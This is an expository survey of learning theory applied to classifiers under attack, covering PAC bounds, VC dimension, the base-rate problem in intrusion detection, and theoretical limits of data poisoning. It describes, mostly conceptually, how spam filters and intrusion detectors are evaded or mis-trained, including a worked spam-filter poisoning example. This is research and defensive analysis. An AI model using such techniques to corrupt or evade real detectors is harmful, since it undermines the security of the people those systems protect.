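# Worst-case limits of machine learning classifiers under attack

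## How learning theory measures capacity and what it assumes about the data

A classifier is a function that assigns each input a label. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and network operators use them to label each connection "attack" or "normal". A learner is an algorithm that produces a classifier from examples with known labels. Engineers usually collect such examples and use a learner rather than write the classifier by hand.

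Statistical learning theory studies how many examples a learner needs before its output can be trusted. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid its foundations around 1970, and in 1984 Leslie Valiant gave it the form most computer scientists use. Its results hold whatever process generates the data, but they require that the same process generate the inputs the classifier receives in use. A spammer or an intruder has good reason to violate this assumption. Most mathematical results about classifiers under attack start from this theory and change one of its assumptions.

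### Probably approximately correct learning

Suppose the inputs are network connections, each described by a list of numbers. Connections are drawn from an unknown probability distribution D, and each has a true label. A classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a random connection from D. The learner receives m examples drawn independently from D and outputs a classifier. No learner can do well on every possible labelling rule, so learning theorists fix a concept class in advance, such as all linear rules, and compare the learner's output with the best rule in that class.

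Valiant's criterion is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) requires that, for every target in the concept class and every distribution D, the learner output a classifier with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The confidence parameter δ allows for an unlucky sample, as when a newcomer to an island tastes a few papayas and finds them all bad, though 70% of the island's papayas are good (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014, *Understanding Machine Learning*). The accuracy parameter ε allows for details of D that a finite sample is bound to miss. The sample complexity is the smallest sample size m with which some learner meets the criterion.

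This version of the criterion assumes that some classifier in the class makes no errors, which theorists call the realizable setting. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, which is rarely plausible in practice, and requires only that the learner's error be at most ε above that of the best classifier in the class. If the best linear rule mislabels 6% of connections, an agnostic learner with ε = 0.01 succeeds if it mislabels at most 7%.

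The most natural learner is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the member of the class that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. A short calculation shows why this works for a finite class in the realizable setting. A classifier with error above ε labels one random example correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, and all m training examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). If the class has N members, the probability that any such classifier makes no training errors is at most N·e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ gives m = ln(N/δ)/ε. With at least that many examples, ERM chooses a classifier with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

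### VC dimension

The calculation fails for linear rules because there are infinitely many of them. It can be adapted because many different rules produce the same labels on any fixed set of points. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures the extent of this overlap. It is the largest number d of points that a concept class can label in every possible way.

In the plane, a linear classifier is a line with "attack" on one side and "normal" on the other. Three points that do not lie on one line can be labelled in eight ways, and a line can produce each labelling by separating one point from the other two or leaving all three on the same side. For any four points, there is a labelling that no line can produce, as Kearns and Vazirani show in the textbook chapter *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* by considering two arrangements. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral,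 no line can label one diagonal pair "attack" and the other pair "normal". If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can give it the opposite label from those three. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3. With n features instead of two, the VC dimension of linear classifiers is n + 1.

For simple classes d often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this does not hold in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class with a single parameter, the frequency of a sine wave, whose VC dimension is infinite because with a high enough frequency the wave can fit any labels on suitably placed points.

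A finite d matters because it limits how many distinct labellings the class can produce on larger sets. Ten points have 1,024 labellings, but a class with d = 3 can realize at most 176 of them. For m points the limit grows like m to the power d, far more slowly than 2^m. Kearns and Vazirani use this to bound the sample size. They draw 2m examples and split them at random into two halves. If a classifier makes at least εm/2 mistakes on the whole set, the probability that they all fall in the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2). They then add up this probability over all the labellings the class can produce on the 2m examples. The number of labellings grows only polynomially in m, while the probability shrinks exponentially, so for large enough m the total falls below any chosen δ.

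If the VC dimension d is infinite, then for every m the class can label some set of 2m points in every possible way. The labels of m examples from that set give no information about the labels of the points not sampled. So for every learner there is a distribution on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

### How many examples

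Up to a constant factor that depends on neither the class nor the distribution, the sample complexity is

- (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting, and
- (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

A linear classifier on 100 features has d = 101. For an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and log(1/δ) is about 3. The realizable formula then gives 104/0.01, or about 10,400 examples, times its constant, and the agnostic formula gives about 1.04 million times its constant. Raising the confidence to 99.9% adds less than 4% to either figure, but halving ε doubles the number of examples in the realizable setting and quadruples it in the agnostic one.

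The unspecified constant can greatly affect the number of examples required. Hanneke cites an explicit lower bound of (d − 1)/(32ε), valid for confidence of 99% or more, which comes to 313 examples for this classifier. The finite-class calculation gives a rough upper limit with no hidden constant. If a computer stores the 100 weights and the threshold as 64-bit numbers, there are at most 2^6464 linear rules, and log(N/δ)/ε comes to roughly 450,000 examples. The gap between these bounds is wide, so the formulas are better for predicting how the requirement scales than for estimating how much data an engineer needs.

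In the agnostic setting, the number of examples needed can grow quadratically in 1/ε even when the labels contain no randomness. Security problems are of this kind: a connection either belongs to an attack or does not, and the only difficulty is that the true rule lies outside the concept class. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, cite a 2014 result of Ben-David and Urner that for every d, some class of dimension d still needs on the order of d/ε² examples when a fixed function determines every label. The 2026 theorem gives a faster rate, but only for classes that also have a finite "diameter".

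All these figures concern data, not computing time. Valiant's original definition also required the learner to run in polynomial time. Later authors often treat data and computing requirements separately, and a class can require few examples even when finding the best classifier in it takes prohibitively long.

### Proper and improper learners

ERM always returns a member of the concept class, which makes it a proper learner. An improper learner may return any classifier, such as a majority vote among several members of the class. A vote among linear rules usually has a boundary with corners, which no single linear rule has.

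In the agnostic setting ERM already achieves the optimal sample complexity. In the realizable setting its guarantee is (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, and Ben-David and colleagues note that the extra log(1/ε) factor is unavoidable for proper learners in general. For the 100-feature classifier, this factor raises the figure from 10,400 to about 46,800, each times a constant. For decades it was unknown whether any learner could avoid the factor. Building on work by Hans Simon, Hanneke proved that an improper learner can. It trains many classifiers on heavily overlapping subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. The proof uses the idea that the vote is wrong only where many of the classifiers are wrong together, which is rarer than individual mistakes. In 2023 Kasper Green Larsen proved the same optimal rate for bagging, an old practical method that trains classifiers on random resamples of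 the data and takes a vote.

The distinction between proper and improper learners amounts to much more than a logarithmic factor when inputs may be altered. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, recount that some classes of VC dimension 1 can then be learned by improper learners but not by any proper learner.

### Random inputs and chosen inputs

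Learning theorists describe PAC guarantees as worst-case, and their proofs even include an adversary, though a weak one. In the textbook of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, the adversary chooses a distribution and a labelling that are hard for the learner, and it can do nothing after that. The training examples and the inputs used to measure error are both drawn at random from that distribution. The guarantee is therefore worst-case over distributions, but it bounds only the average error over inputs.

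*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* explains why requiring a learner to succeed on every distribution is less severe than it sounds. The learner may never see certain rare examples in training, but it can ignore them because they add almost nothing to an error measured on the same distribution. The standard proof that learning needs many examples also relies on the learner missing rare examples. It puts nearly all the probability on one easy point and spreads the remaining 8ε over d − 1 others, whose labels are random. Until the learner has drawn about half of those rare points, it can only guess the labels of the rest. A well-trained classifier's mistakes may therefore fall on the kinds of examples that were rare in its training data.

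A filter with an error of 1% under the data distribution D makes about 100 mistakes on 10,000 messages drawn at random from D. If an attacker knows where the mistakes lie and submits 10,000 messages only from that region, the filter gets every one wrong. Its error under D is still 1%, so the PAC guarantee still holds. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, that even a classifier with 100% accuracy can mislabel a great many inputs, provided that their total probability is zero.

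A classifier with a single threshold shows where errors occur. Suppose each connection has one suspicion score, and the true rule is "attack" above some unknown value. About 369 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The learned threshold lies between the highest "normal" score and the lowest "attack" score in the sample, and all the mistakes fall between the learned and true thresholds. If the learned threshold is too high, an intruder can evade detection with any score in that interval. Such scores may be rare in ordinary traffic, but nothing prevents the intruder from producing one every time.

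More data shrinks the region where the classifier errs, but the argument still holds. In the realizable setting, cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% takes a hundred times as many examples. For the 100-feature classifier, that is about 1.04 million times the constant. If the error is exactly ε, an attacker who tries random inputs and sees the verdicts now needs about 10,000 attempts on average to find a mistake, up from 100. This helps the defender, but the gain is limited because the attacker can reuse a mistake until someone notices, and because few attackers search at random.

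A classifier's error can overstate the risk of attack, because an error region is useful to an attacker only where it contains inputs that serve the attacker's purpose. A false alarm on harmless traffic does not help an intruder get in, and malware that stops working when disguised is no longer malware. Overall error can also understate the risk, because a useless classifier can have a low error. If one connection in a thousand is an attack, a rule that labels everything "normal" has an error of 0.1% and detects no attacks. Kearns and Li avoid the second problem by bounding the error on positive and negative examples separately, although each bound is still an average within its group.

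Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observe that statistical malware detectors have some test error, and that companies often deploy them assuming that a motivated attacker can get past them. Companies use such detectors where the incentive to evade them is weak, for example against known malware families used by unsophisticated attackers.

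Learning theory can drop the assumption that training and test inputs share a distribution only by giving something up, such as the requirement that a classifier label every input. Suppose the true "normal" range is an unknown interval on a line, and every training input is normal and lies between 0 and 1. If an attacker submits the value 5, either label may be wrong, because the intervals from −1 to 2 and from −1 to 6 fit the training data equally well and only the second contains 5. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) states that no guarantee for arbitrary test inputs existed before it, even for intervals. Its own guarantee depends on a classifier that may decline to answer.

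### A taxonomy of attacks

Security researchers call the shared-distribution assumption stationarity. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks along three independent axes, and many later papers extend their classification.

*Influence* distinguishes attacks on training from attacks on the trained classifier. A causative attack, which later authors usually call poisoning, alters the training data. An exploratory attack probes or analyses the trained classifier, without affecting training, to find inputs that it mislabels. Evasion means submitting an altered input to get past the classifier.

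*Security violation* describes the kind of mistake the attacker wants to cause. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs labelled "normal". An availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes unusable and its administrator may switch it off.

*Specificity* is a continuous axis that runs from targeted attacks, which need a mistake on one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which succeed with any of a broad class of mistakes.

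Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, filled in all eight combinations with hypothetical attacks on a spam filter:

| Attack | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| On training, targeted | Mis-train the filter to pass one planned spam message | Mis-train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| On training, indiscriminate | Mis-train it to pass any one of several planned messages | Mis-train it to block ordinary mail broadly |
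| On the trained classifier, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one chosen inbox |
| On the trained classifier, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam message | Flood any of several inboxes |

In their example of mis-training, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that registers only which single words occur cannot tell the two apart. If it retrains on the harmless version with the label "normal", it may later let the sales pitch through. The trick works only if the filter retrains before the campaign begins, and it is harder to use with words that strongly indicate spam.

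The influence axis corresponds directly to the assumptions of PAC learning. In an attack on training, some examples are no longer drawn from D. Kearns and Li bounded the share of such corrupted examples that any learner can tolerate. An attack on the trained classifier leaves the training sample intact but changes where the test inputs come from, so the average error over D, which ε bounds, is no longer the relevant quantity. Many deployed systems are open to both attacks because they retrain on the traffic they have just classified. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that retraining lets a classifier follow legitimate changes in the data, but also gives an attacker the chance to steer those changes in steps small enough to be hard to detect.

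## Network intrusion detection and the neglect of malicious scenarios

A network intrusion detection system monitors an organization's traffic and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. In 2010 most systems in use compared traffic with signatures, which are hand-written descriptions of known attacks. A signature cannot match an attack that nobody has described. Researchers therefore proposed anomaly detection, in which a learner builds a profile of normal activity and the system reports whatever departs from it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces the idea to a 1980 report by James Anderson, who suggested that unusual hours or volumes of use could expose someone working under a stolen identity.

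Intrusion detection should have been an obvious reason to study learning under attack, since every attack in the data comes from someone who may want to avoid being noticed. Yet researchers studied capacity and sample complexity for decades with little attention to attackers. The history of intrusion detection suggests several reasons for this neglect.

### Much research, few deployments

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson found that very few learned intrusion detectors were in operation, despite a large academic literature on them. They asked why machine learning had succeeded in product recommendation and spam filtering but not in intrusion detection.

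Part of their answer is that errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation or spam filtering. An online shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, because the customer keeps browsing. A spam filter must not discard ordinary mail, but it can let some spam through, so its designers can tune it to catch only the obvious cases. Both kinds of error matter in intrusion detection, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and one missed attack can do serious damage.

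Training data is also scarcer than for spam filters, which learn from large collections of both spam and ordinary mail. Network operators seldom share traffic because it contains private communications, and there are no examples of attacks that have yet to be invented. Anomaly detectors therefore usually learn from normal traffic alone. PAC guarantees then help little, because the rule "everything is normal" makes no errors on such a sample. The designer has to assume that unusual traffic is hostile, but often it is not. A new backup program, for example, can produce patterns that the network has never carried before. Sommer and Paxson call the difference between "unusual" and "attack" a semantic gap.

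Normal traffic varies so much, even within a day, that a stable profile is hard to build. Evaluation is also difficult because the best-known public data sets came from a simulated network of the late 1990s and were badly out of date by 2010. Axelsson had already objected to the evaluation behind these data sets because the developers had training data very similar to the data on which the evaluators later tested their systems.

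Sommer and Paxson gave evasion less weight than these other obstacles. They accepted that attackers can adapt to a learned detector, but argued that this takes time and expertise, and that most attackers look for any vulnerable machine rather than one chosen victim. They advised researchers to solve the other problems first. This argument weakens once attackers can automate evasion. Rieck (2011), in *Computer Security and Machine Learning*, observed that attack tools already came with evasion techniques, and Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, describe tools that let unskilled attackers produce stealthier variants on a large scale. Neither account is specific to learned detectors, so they show only that evasion in general had become easy.

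### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Attacks are so rare that a detector with excellent error rates can be useless even if no attacker adapts to it. Suppose that one event in 100,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal events. In ten million events, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

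In general, if a share p of events are attacks, the detection rate is t and the false alarm rate is f, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Even catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real in the example only from 0.98% to 0.99%. To make half of the alarms real, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

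Axelsson considered a similar case: a site with a couple of dozen users, 100,000 events a day and two intrusions. He had few measurements of real intrusions and chose these frequencies as plausible assumptions. He assumed at first that the detector misses nothing. At a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, it produces one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms are real. At one in 1,000, it produces 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms are real. A security officer might just have time to investigate them all, but Axelsson believed the officer would soon learn to ignore them. He also expected the problem to grow, since faster computers would generate more records while intrusions probably would not keep pace. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) still described relatively high numbers of false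 positives and argued that researchers should analyse them as closely as detected attacks.

The sample complexity formulas show how much data such low rates require. If one event in 100,000 is an attack, missing a tenth of the attacks adds only one in a million to a classifier's overall error. A bound on overall error therefore ensures that the classifier catches 90% of attacks only if ε is at most one in a million. For the linear classifier on 100 features, the realizable formula then gives 104 million labelled events and the agnostic formula gives 104 trillion, each multiplied by the formula's constant. A sample of 104 million would contain about 1,000 attacks, and somebody would have to identify each one.

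### Explanations for the neglect

Researchers in the field acknowledged the neglect at the time, though its causes are harder to establish. One stated aim of the 2007 NIPS workshop *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security* was to draw wider attention to security problems at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013), a report on a later meeting of machine learning and security researchers, noted that there had been only limited research on learners with provable robustness to attack.

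The study of capacity probably neglected malicious scenarios mainly because it assumed that training and test data come from the same source. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, observes that the designers of almost all learning algorithms assumed identical training and test distributions. The proof of the VC bounds depends on this assumption, because its random split of the sample is no longer random if an attacker chooses the test inputs. The claim that this led theorists to neglect attackers is an inference, though a natural one, since people tend to study problems that their tools can solve.

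Early successes in benign settings may also have contributed to the neglect of malicious scenarios. This too is an inference, but the exceptions support it. Spam filtering was an early success that faced active opponents, and Biggio and Roli date the first work on adversarial machine learning to studies of spam filters in 2004. They also mention earlier experiments in which researchers deceived fingerprint readers with fake fingerprints made of plastic-like materials. In both cases people already relied on the systems under attack. Learned intrusion detectors, by contrast, were mostly research prototypes, so intruders had little reason to study them and researchers had few real attacks on them to analyse.

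The role of benchmarks is better documented. Rieck contrasts security with other applications of machine learning, where a single quality such as accuracy often decides which method is best. He found that most earlier work on learning for security considered only how well and how fast a method worked. The organizers of *Machine Learning and Security*, a panel hosted by the cyber-physical systems research network CPS-VO, complained that all evaluations used off-the-shelf malware, which does not adapt to the detector.

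Standard test procedures can build in the assumption that training and test data are alike, which an attacker would violate. In k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide one data set into k parts, train a classifier on all but one part, and test it on the remaining one, repeating this for each part. The division is usually random, which ensures that the training and test data are similar. *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues), the report of a 2022 seminar, includes a talk in which Fabio Pierazzi said that security researchers had adopted this practice without a deep understanding of how malware changes over time. When he and his co-workers divided Android apps into training and test sets chronologically, the performance of leading malware detectors decayed quickly. At the same seminar, Giovanni Apruzzese argued that reviewers judge experiments on unfamiliar data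 sets more harshly, although the familiar ones can be flawed. One of his examples was a widely used intrusion detection data set from 2017.

Rieck gives a blunter explanation, writing that many researchers had "exploited security solely as a playground for benchmarking learning methods". This is his judgement as someone working in the field, and he does not support it with a count of papers. If he is right, it would explain much of the neglect, because a researcher who needs attack data only to compare two algorithms has no reason to ask how attackers would respond to the better one.

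Sommer and Paxson considered evasion of intrusion detection systems but recommended leaving it until later, because learned detectors were failing for more ordinary reasons. Their advice cannot explain why researchers neglected evasion in earlier decades, but it shows that informed researchers could set it aside deliberately.

### Early exceptions and later growth

Some theorists did consider malice. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, a year after he introduced PAC learning, Valiant (1985) considered training data in which an adversary may replace a share of the examples with anything. He suspected that learning was possible only if that share was very low. Kearns and Li, who first presented their work in 1988, formally supported this suspicion by bounding the share that any learner can tolerate.

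Kearns and Li's motivating examples include a teacher who sometimes makes mistakes and communication equipment that garbles data in bursts, but no intruders. They assumed the worst about errors for consistency with Valiant's model, which makes no assumption about the distribution of the data. They saw no better grounds for assuming that errors are well behaved. Their adversary is therefore mainly a way to obtain general results, and it has no influence on the test inputs.

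In 1988 Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied a milder model, random classification noise, in which each label flips independently with a fixed probability below one half. Many efficient learners can be adapted to such noise, which makes it attractive to study, but an attacker would not pick which labels to flip at random. Research on the harsher models continues as a specialty within learning theory, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still starts from Valiant's 1985 model.

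Meanwhile, security researchers built a largely separate literature of practical attacks and defences. It was small at first. A special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* on adversarial environments carried four papers in 2010, and the meeting that Joseph and colleagues describe had 22 invited presentations. Attention rose sharply from 2014, after Christian Szegedy and co-workers showed that changes too small for people to notice could make deep neural networks misclassify images. By 2018, Biggio and Roli could cite more than 150 papers posted to one preprint server in two years. These figures measure different things, so they cannot give a rate of growth, but the difference in scale is clear.

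The new interest centred on images, and Biggio and Roli complain that many newcomers thought the field began in 2014 and rediscovered what security researchers already knew. Researchers also learned less than the number of papers suggests. At the 2022 seminar, Antonio Cinà and Maura Pintor said that many proposed defences had looked robust only because the attacks used to test them failed for reasons unrelated to the defences. They also said that leading studies of poisoning rely on unrealistic assumptions or do not scale to production systems.

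### Learning in the first line of defence

According to Rieck, Sommer and Paxson concluded that, in practice, learning should serve only to preprocess data. Rieck disagreed because the main advantage of a learned detector is that it may recognize an attack for which no signature exists, and it can do so only if it examines traffic directly. He argued for placing learning in the first line of defence, provided that designers meet five requirements: effectiveness, speed, transparency, controllability and robustness. The first two had already received most of the attention.

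Transparency means that the operator can understand why the system raised an alarm. Rieck suggested converting statistical models into text patterns and rules, which an operator can read and edit. Controllability means that the operator can correct wrong decisions and adapt the system as the network changes. He proposed using honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract intruders, to supply examples of attacks. The detector would learn from both the honeypots' records and the operator's corrections.

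This design addresses the semantic gap and the shortage of data, but it depends on an operator who reads the alarms. Axelsson's arithmetic suggests that operators will stop reading them unless false alarms are extremely rare. An intruder who recognizes a honeypot can also choose what training data the detector gets from it.

Rieck was optimistic about robustness, writing that designers who plan for attacks from the start can build learners that withstand several kinds of attack, for example by randomizing the learning process or combining diverse models. He cited two systems built on these ideas, but such examples do not show what an attacker who knows the design could achieve. In 2022, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues still knew of no comprehensive theory for the security of machine learning, and they described most proposed defences as heuristics without formal guarantees.

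Companies already use machine learning to defend against cyber-threats without such a theory. *The Role of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Apruzzese, Laskov and colleagues, 2022) presents two case studies of these industrial systems. There is much less evidence on how they fare against adaptive attackers. At the 2022 seminar, Kathrin Grosse described interviews with 15 practitioners and a survey of 139, covering machine learning in industry generally. Both poisoning and evasion had occurred in practice, though neither seemed frequent. Some interviewees confused attacks on a classifier with failures elsewhere in the system, such as bypassed access controls, so the reports are a rough guide at best. Grosse also found that companies often gave less attention to the security of their learned components than to access control or cryptography.

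## Training data of which an attacker controls a share

Many classifiers learn from data that strangers can influence, such as messages sent to a spam filter or web pages that a language model may later learn from. An attacker usually controls only part of the training data, and theorists have worked out how much damage a given share can do in a single round of training. The damage depends heavily on whether the attacker wants to raise the overall error or cause one particular mistake.

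### Malicious noise

In the model that Valiant proposed in 1985, now called malicious noise, the learner requests examples one at a time. With probability 1 − η it receives an honest example from the distribution D, and with probability η the adversary supplies any input with any label. Chance determines which requests the adversary answers. Kearns and Li assume that the adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true classifier, D and the current state of the learner's computation.

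A short argument gives the limit on accuracy. Suppose two classifiers in the concept class agree on everything except one input, which D produces with probability ε. One classifier labels that input "attack" and the other labels it "normal". If "attack" is correct, honest copies of the input labeled "attack" make up a share (1 − η)ε of the sample. The adversary uses its whole share η for copies labeled "normal". When η = (1 − η)ε, the two labels occur equally often. If "normal" is correct and the adversary submits "attack" instead, the learner receives the same mixture. It therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and in one of them its classifier will have an error of ε.

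Solving the equation gives η = ε/(1 + ε). An attacker with a larger share can achieve the same effect by behaving honestly part of the time, so a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if η is below ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 1%, the attacker must control less than about 0.99% of the data. In a sample of 10,100 examples, 100 false copies of the disputed input are enough to cancel the 100 or so honest ones. A larger sample doesn't help, because both numbers grow in proportion to it.

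An attacker with a share η can force an error of η/(1 − η), which is 5.3% for a share of 5%. In the realizable setting, ERM does no worse than this if it has enough data. The true classifier disagrees only with corrupted examples, which make up a share η of the sample, and ERM never chooses a classifier with more disagreements than the true one. A classifier with error e disagrees with about (1 − η)e of the sample on honest examples alone. For the classifier ERM chooses, (1 − η)e is therefore at most about η, so e is at most about η/(1 − η). Kearns and Li prove a version that allows for sampling error and guarantees success when η is below ε/4. However, finding the classifier with the fewest disagreements may take exponential time.

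The limit is much lower for a learner trained on only one kind of example, as most anomaly detectors are. Kearns and Li show that, for a class of VC dimension d and a target error of ε, such a learner tolerates an attacker's share of less than ε/(d − 1) if it must succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/d. For the linear classifier on 100 features and an error of 1%, this is 0.01% of the data. In their construction, the true rule excludes one of d inputs. The attacker adds the excluded input as often as each of the others appears in the honest data, so the learner can't tell which one is excluded.

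Learning also takes more examples as η approaches the limit ε/(1 + ε), where it becomes impossible. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors proved in 1999 that when η is Δ below this limit, the learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors. For the 100-feature classifier and an error of 1%, this formula gives about 21,000 examples at η = 0.5%, 124,000 at 0.9% and 2 million at 0.98%, up to a constant factor. ERM can need about dε/Δ² examples, or 1.2 million at η = 0.9%.

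They also showed that the limit is higher for a classifier that may toss a coin: 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 1.96% for an error of 1%. A coin toss is wrong only half the time on the disputed input, so the adversary has to create doubt about an input that occurs with probability 2ε to cause an error of ε.

### Nasty noise

*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) gives the adversary more control by letting it see the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. The number of replacements is still random, with an average of η times the sample size. Because this adversary can remove honest examples as well as insert false ones, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee rises to 2η. Suppose that η is 1% and that two classifiers disagree on an input of probability 2%. A sample of 10,000 contains about 200 copies of that input. The adversary can relabel about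 100 of them, so that both labels appear equally often and the sample doesn't show which classifier is correct. Any class of classifiers with finite VC dimension can be learned to any error above 2η, though not necessarily in a reasonable time.

A spammer who sends messages from a few accounts resembles the malicious adversary, while an insider who can edit a stored data set resembles the nasty one. With unlimited computing time, the two adversaries differ little, because ERM achieves an error proportional to η against both. Guy Blanc, Yizhi Huang, Tal Malkin and Rocco Servedio asked in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* whether the difference stays small for polynomial-time learners.

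If learners must cope with every distribution D, an efficient learner with error ε under malicious noise at rate η can provably be converted into an efficient learner with error about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate. The best possible error under malicious noise is η/(1 − η). A learner that achieves it is converted into one with error about 2η, which is the best possible under nasty noise.

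The result is very different when D is fixed in advance, for example as the uniform distribution. For any ratio r, there is a concept class that an efficient learner can learn accurately with malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient learner can learn to even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r. This result depends on the unproved hardness assumption that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

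The learner in this construction uses contradictory examples, which are two copies of one input with opposite labels. At least one copy in each pair must come from the adversary, which reveals something about its behaviour. For learners that ignore contradictory pairs, the gap shrinks to a factor of two. If such a learner succeeds at a malicious noise rate η, an efficient learner exists for any nasty noise rate below η/2.

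### Poisoning aimed at one input

Many attackers care about how one particular input is labeled, not about overall error. For example, a loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's training data wants one application approved. In targeted poisoning, the attacker sees the training sample and one random test input, and may then replace up to a share η of the sample. The learner trains on the altered sample and labels that input. The learner's error is the probability that the attacker succeeds, over random samples and test inputs.

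Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that the best achievable error in the realizable setting is proportional to dη. The factor d appears because the attacker knows the target input and can use the whole budget on it. Suppose D gives each of d − 1 rare inputs a probability just below η and gives one common input the remaining probability. If the target is rare, the attacker can usually replace every training example that shows it, so the learner has to guess its label. This happens for a share of about dη of test inputs. An attacker who does not know the target can erase only one rare input from the training data with the same budget.

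A learner can achieve an error of this order by dividing its n examples into 10ηn blocks, training a classifier on each block, and taking a majority vote of the classifiers. The attacker can corrupt at most ηn examples and therefore at most a tenth of the votes. Each block contains 1/(10η) examples, so an optimal learner trained on a clean block has an error on the order of dη. The correct majority is too large for the attacker to overturn, except on a share of inputs that is also on the order of dη.

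The vote also gives a certificate for each prediction. If 90 of 100 blocks vote "attack", the attacker must change at least 40 examples to change the prediction. Hanneke and colleagues give a learner that certifies that its predictions would stay the same under about ηn changed examples, for all but a share of order dη of inputs. Such a certificate guarantees only that poisoning would not have changed the prediction, which may still be wrong.

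The agnostic setting is harder. Hanneke and colleagues showed that an attacker who alters a small share of the sample can force any deterministic learner to an error of about twice the best in the class. Their idea applies to a single input whose label is a nearly fair coin toss, where the best possible error is close to one half. A deterministic learner must output "attack" for some samples and "normal" for others, and for some bias of the coin, typical samples lie close to the point where its output changes. An attacker who knows the test label can then make the learner output the wrong label almost every time by altering a small share of the sample.

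Randomized learners can avoid this. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that the best excess error a randomized learner can achieve is about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. The learner in their proof picks a classifier at random, giving exponentially less weight to those with more training mistakes, so changing a few examples shifts the probabilities only slightly. A learner can achieve the same rate even if the attacker sees its random bits before choosing the poison.

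The lower bound comes from the coin example. Without poison, the learner must almost always answer "normal" when the probability of "attack" is √η below one half, and "attack" when it is √η above. Somewhere in between, there must be a point where shifting that probability by about η changes the chance of answering "attack" by about √η, and the attacker exploits that point. Chornomaz and colleagues also show that more data does not remove the problem, because for every learner there is a single distribution on which the excess error returns to this level at infinitely many sample sizes.

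For an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data of a classifier with d = 101, the formulas give:

| Attack | Best achievable error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise, realizable | η/(1 − η) | 0.1% |
| Nasty noise, realizable | 2η | 0.2% |
| Targeted, realizable | order of dη | 10% |
| Targeted, agnostic (excess error) | order of √(dη) | 32% |

The last two values omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they indicate only the scale. They are also worst cases over distributions, so a particular data set may be much safer.

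### Poison with correct labels

Having experts check every label does not fully prevent poisoning. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can only add correctly labeled examples. In the realizable setting, such an attacker cannot raise the overall error of ERM much, but can still cause mistakes on examples they choose.

One example uses suspicion scores between 0 and 1, all of which are in fact normal. The learner labels as "attack" the longest interval that contains no normal training example. The attacker picks a target score and adds normal examples everywhere else until the gap around the target is the longest, so the learner labels the target "attack". Every score absent from the training data is vulnerable in this way, even though the classifier is wrong only on one short interval. A learner that returns the shortest interval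 consistent with the data is safe from this attack, because extra correct examples never cause it to make a new mistake.

For linear classifiers with two or more features, no learner can keep the share of vulnerable inputs small if the attacker can add unlimited correctly labeled examples. Learning becomes possible if the data leave a gap around the true boundary, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. If the attacker can add at most t examples, the learner needs on the order of dt/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, to keep the vulnerable share below ε. The attacker's share of the training data can therefore be at most about ε/d, which is consistent with the dη rate for targeted poisoning.

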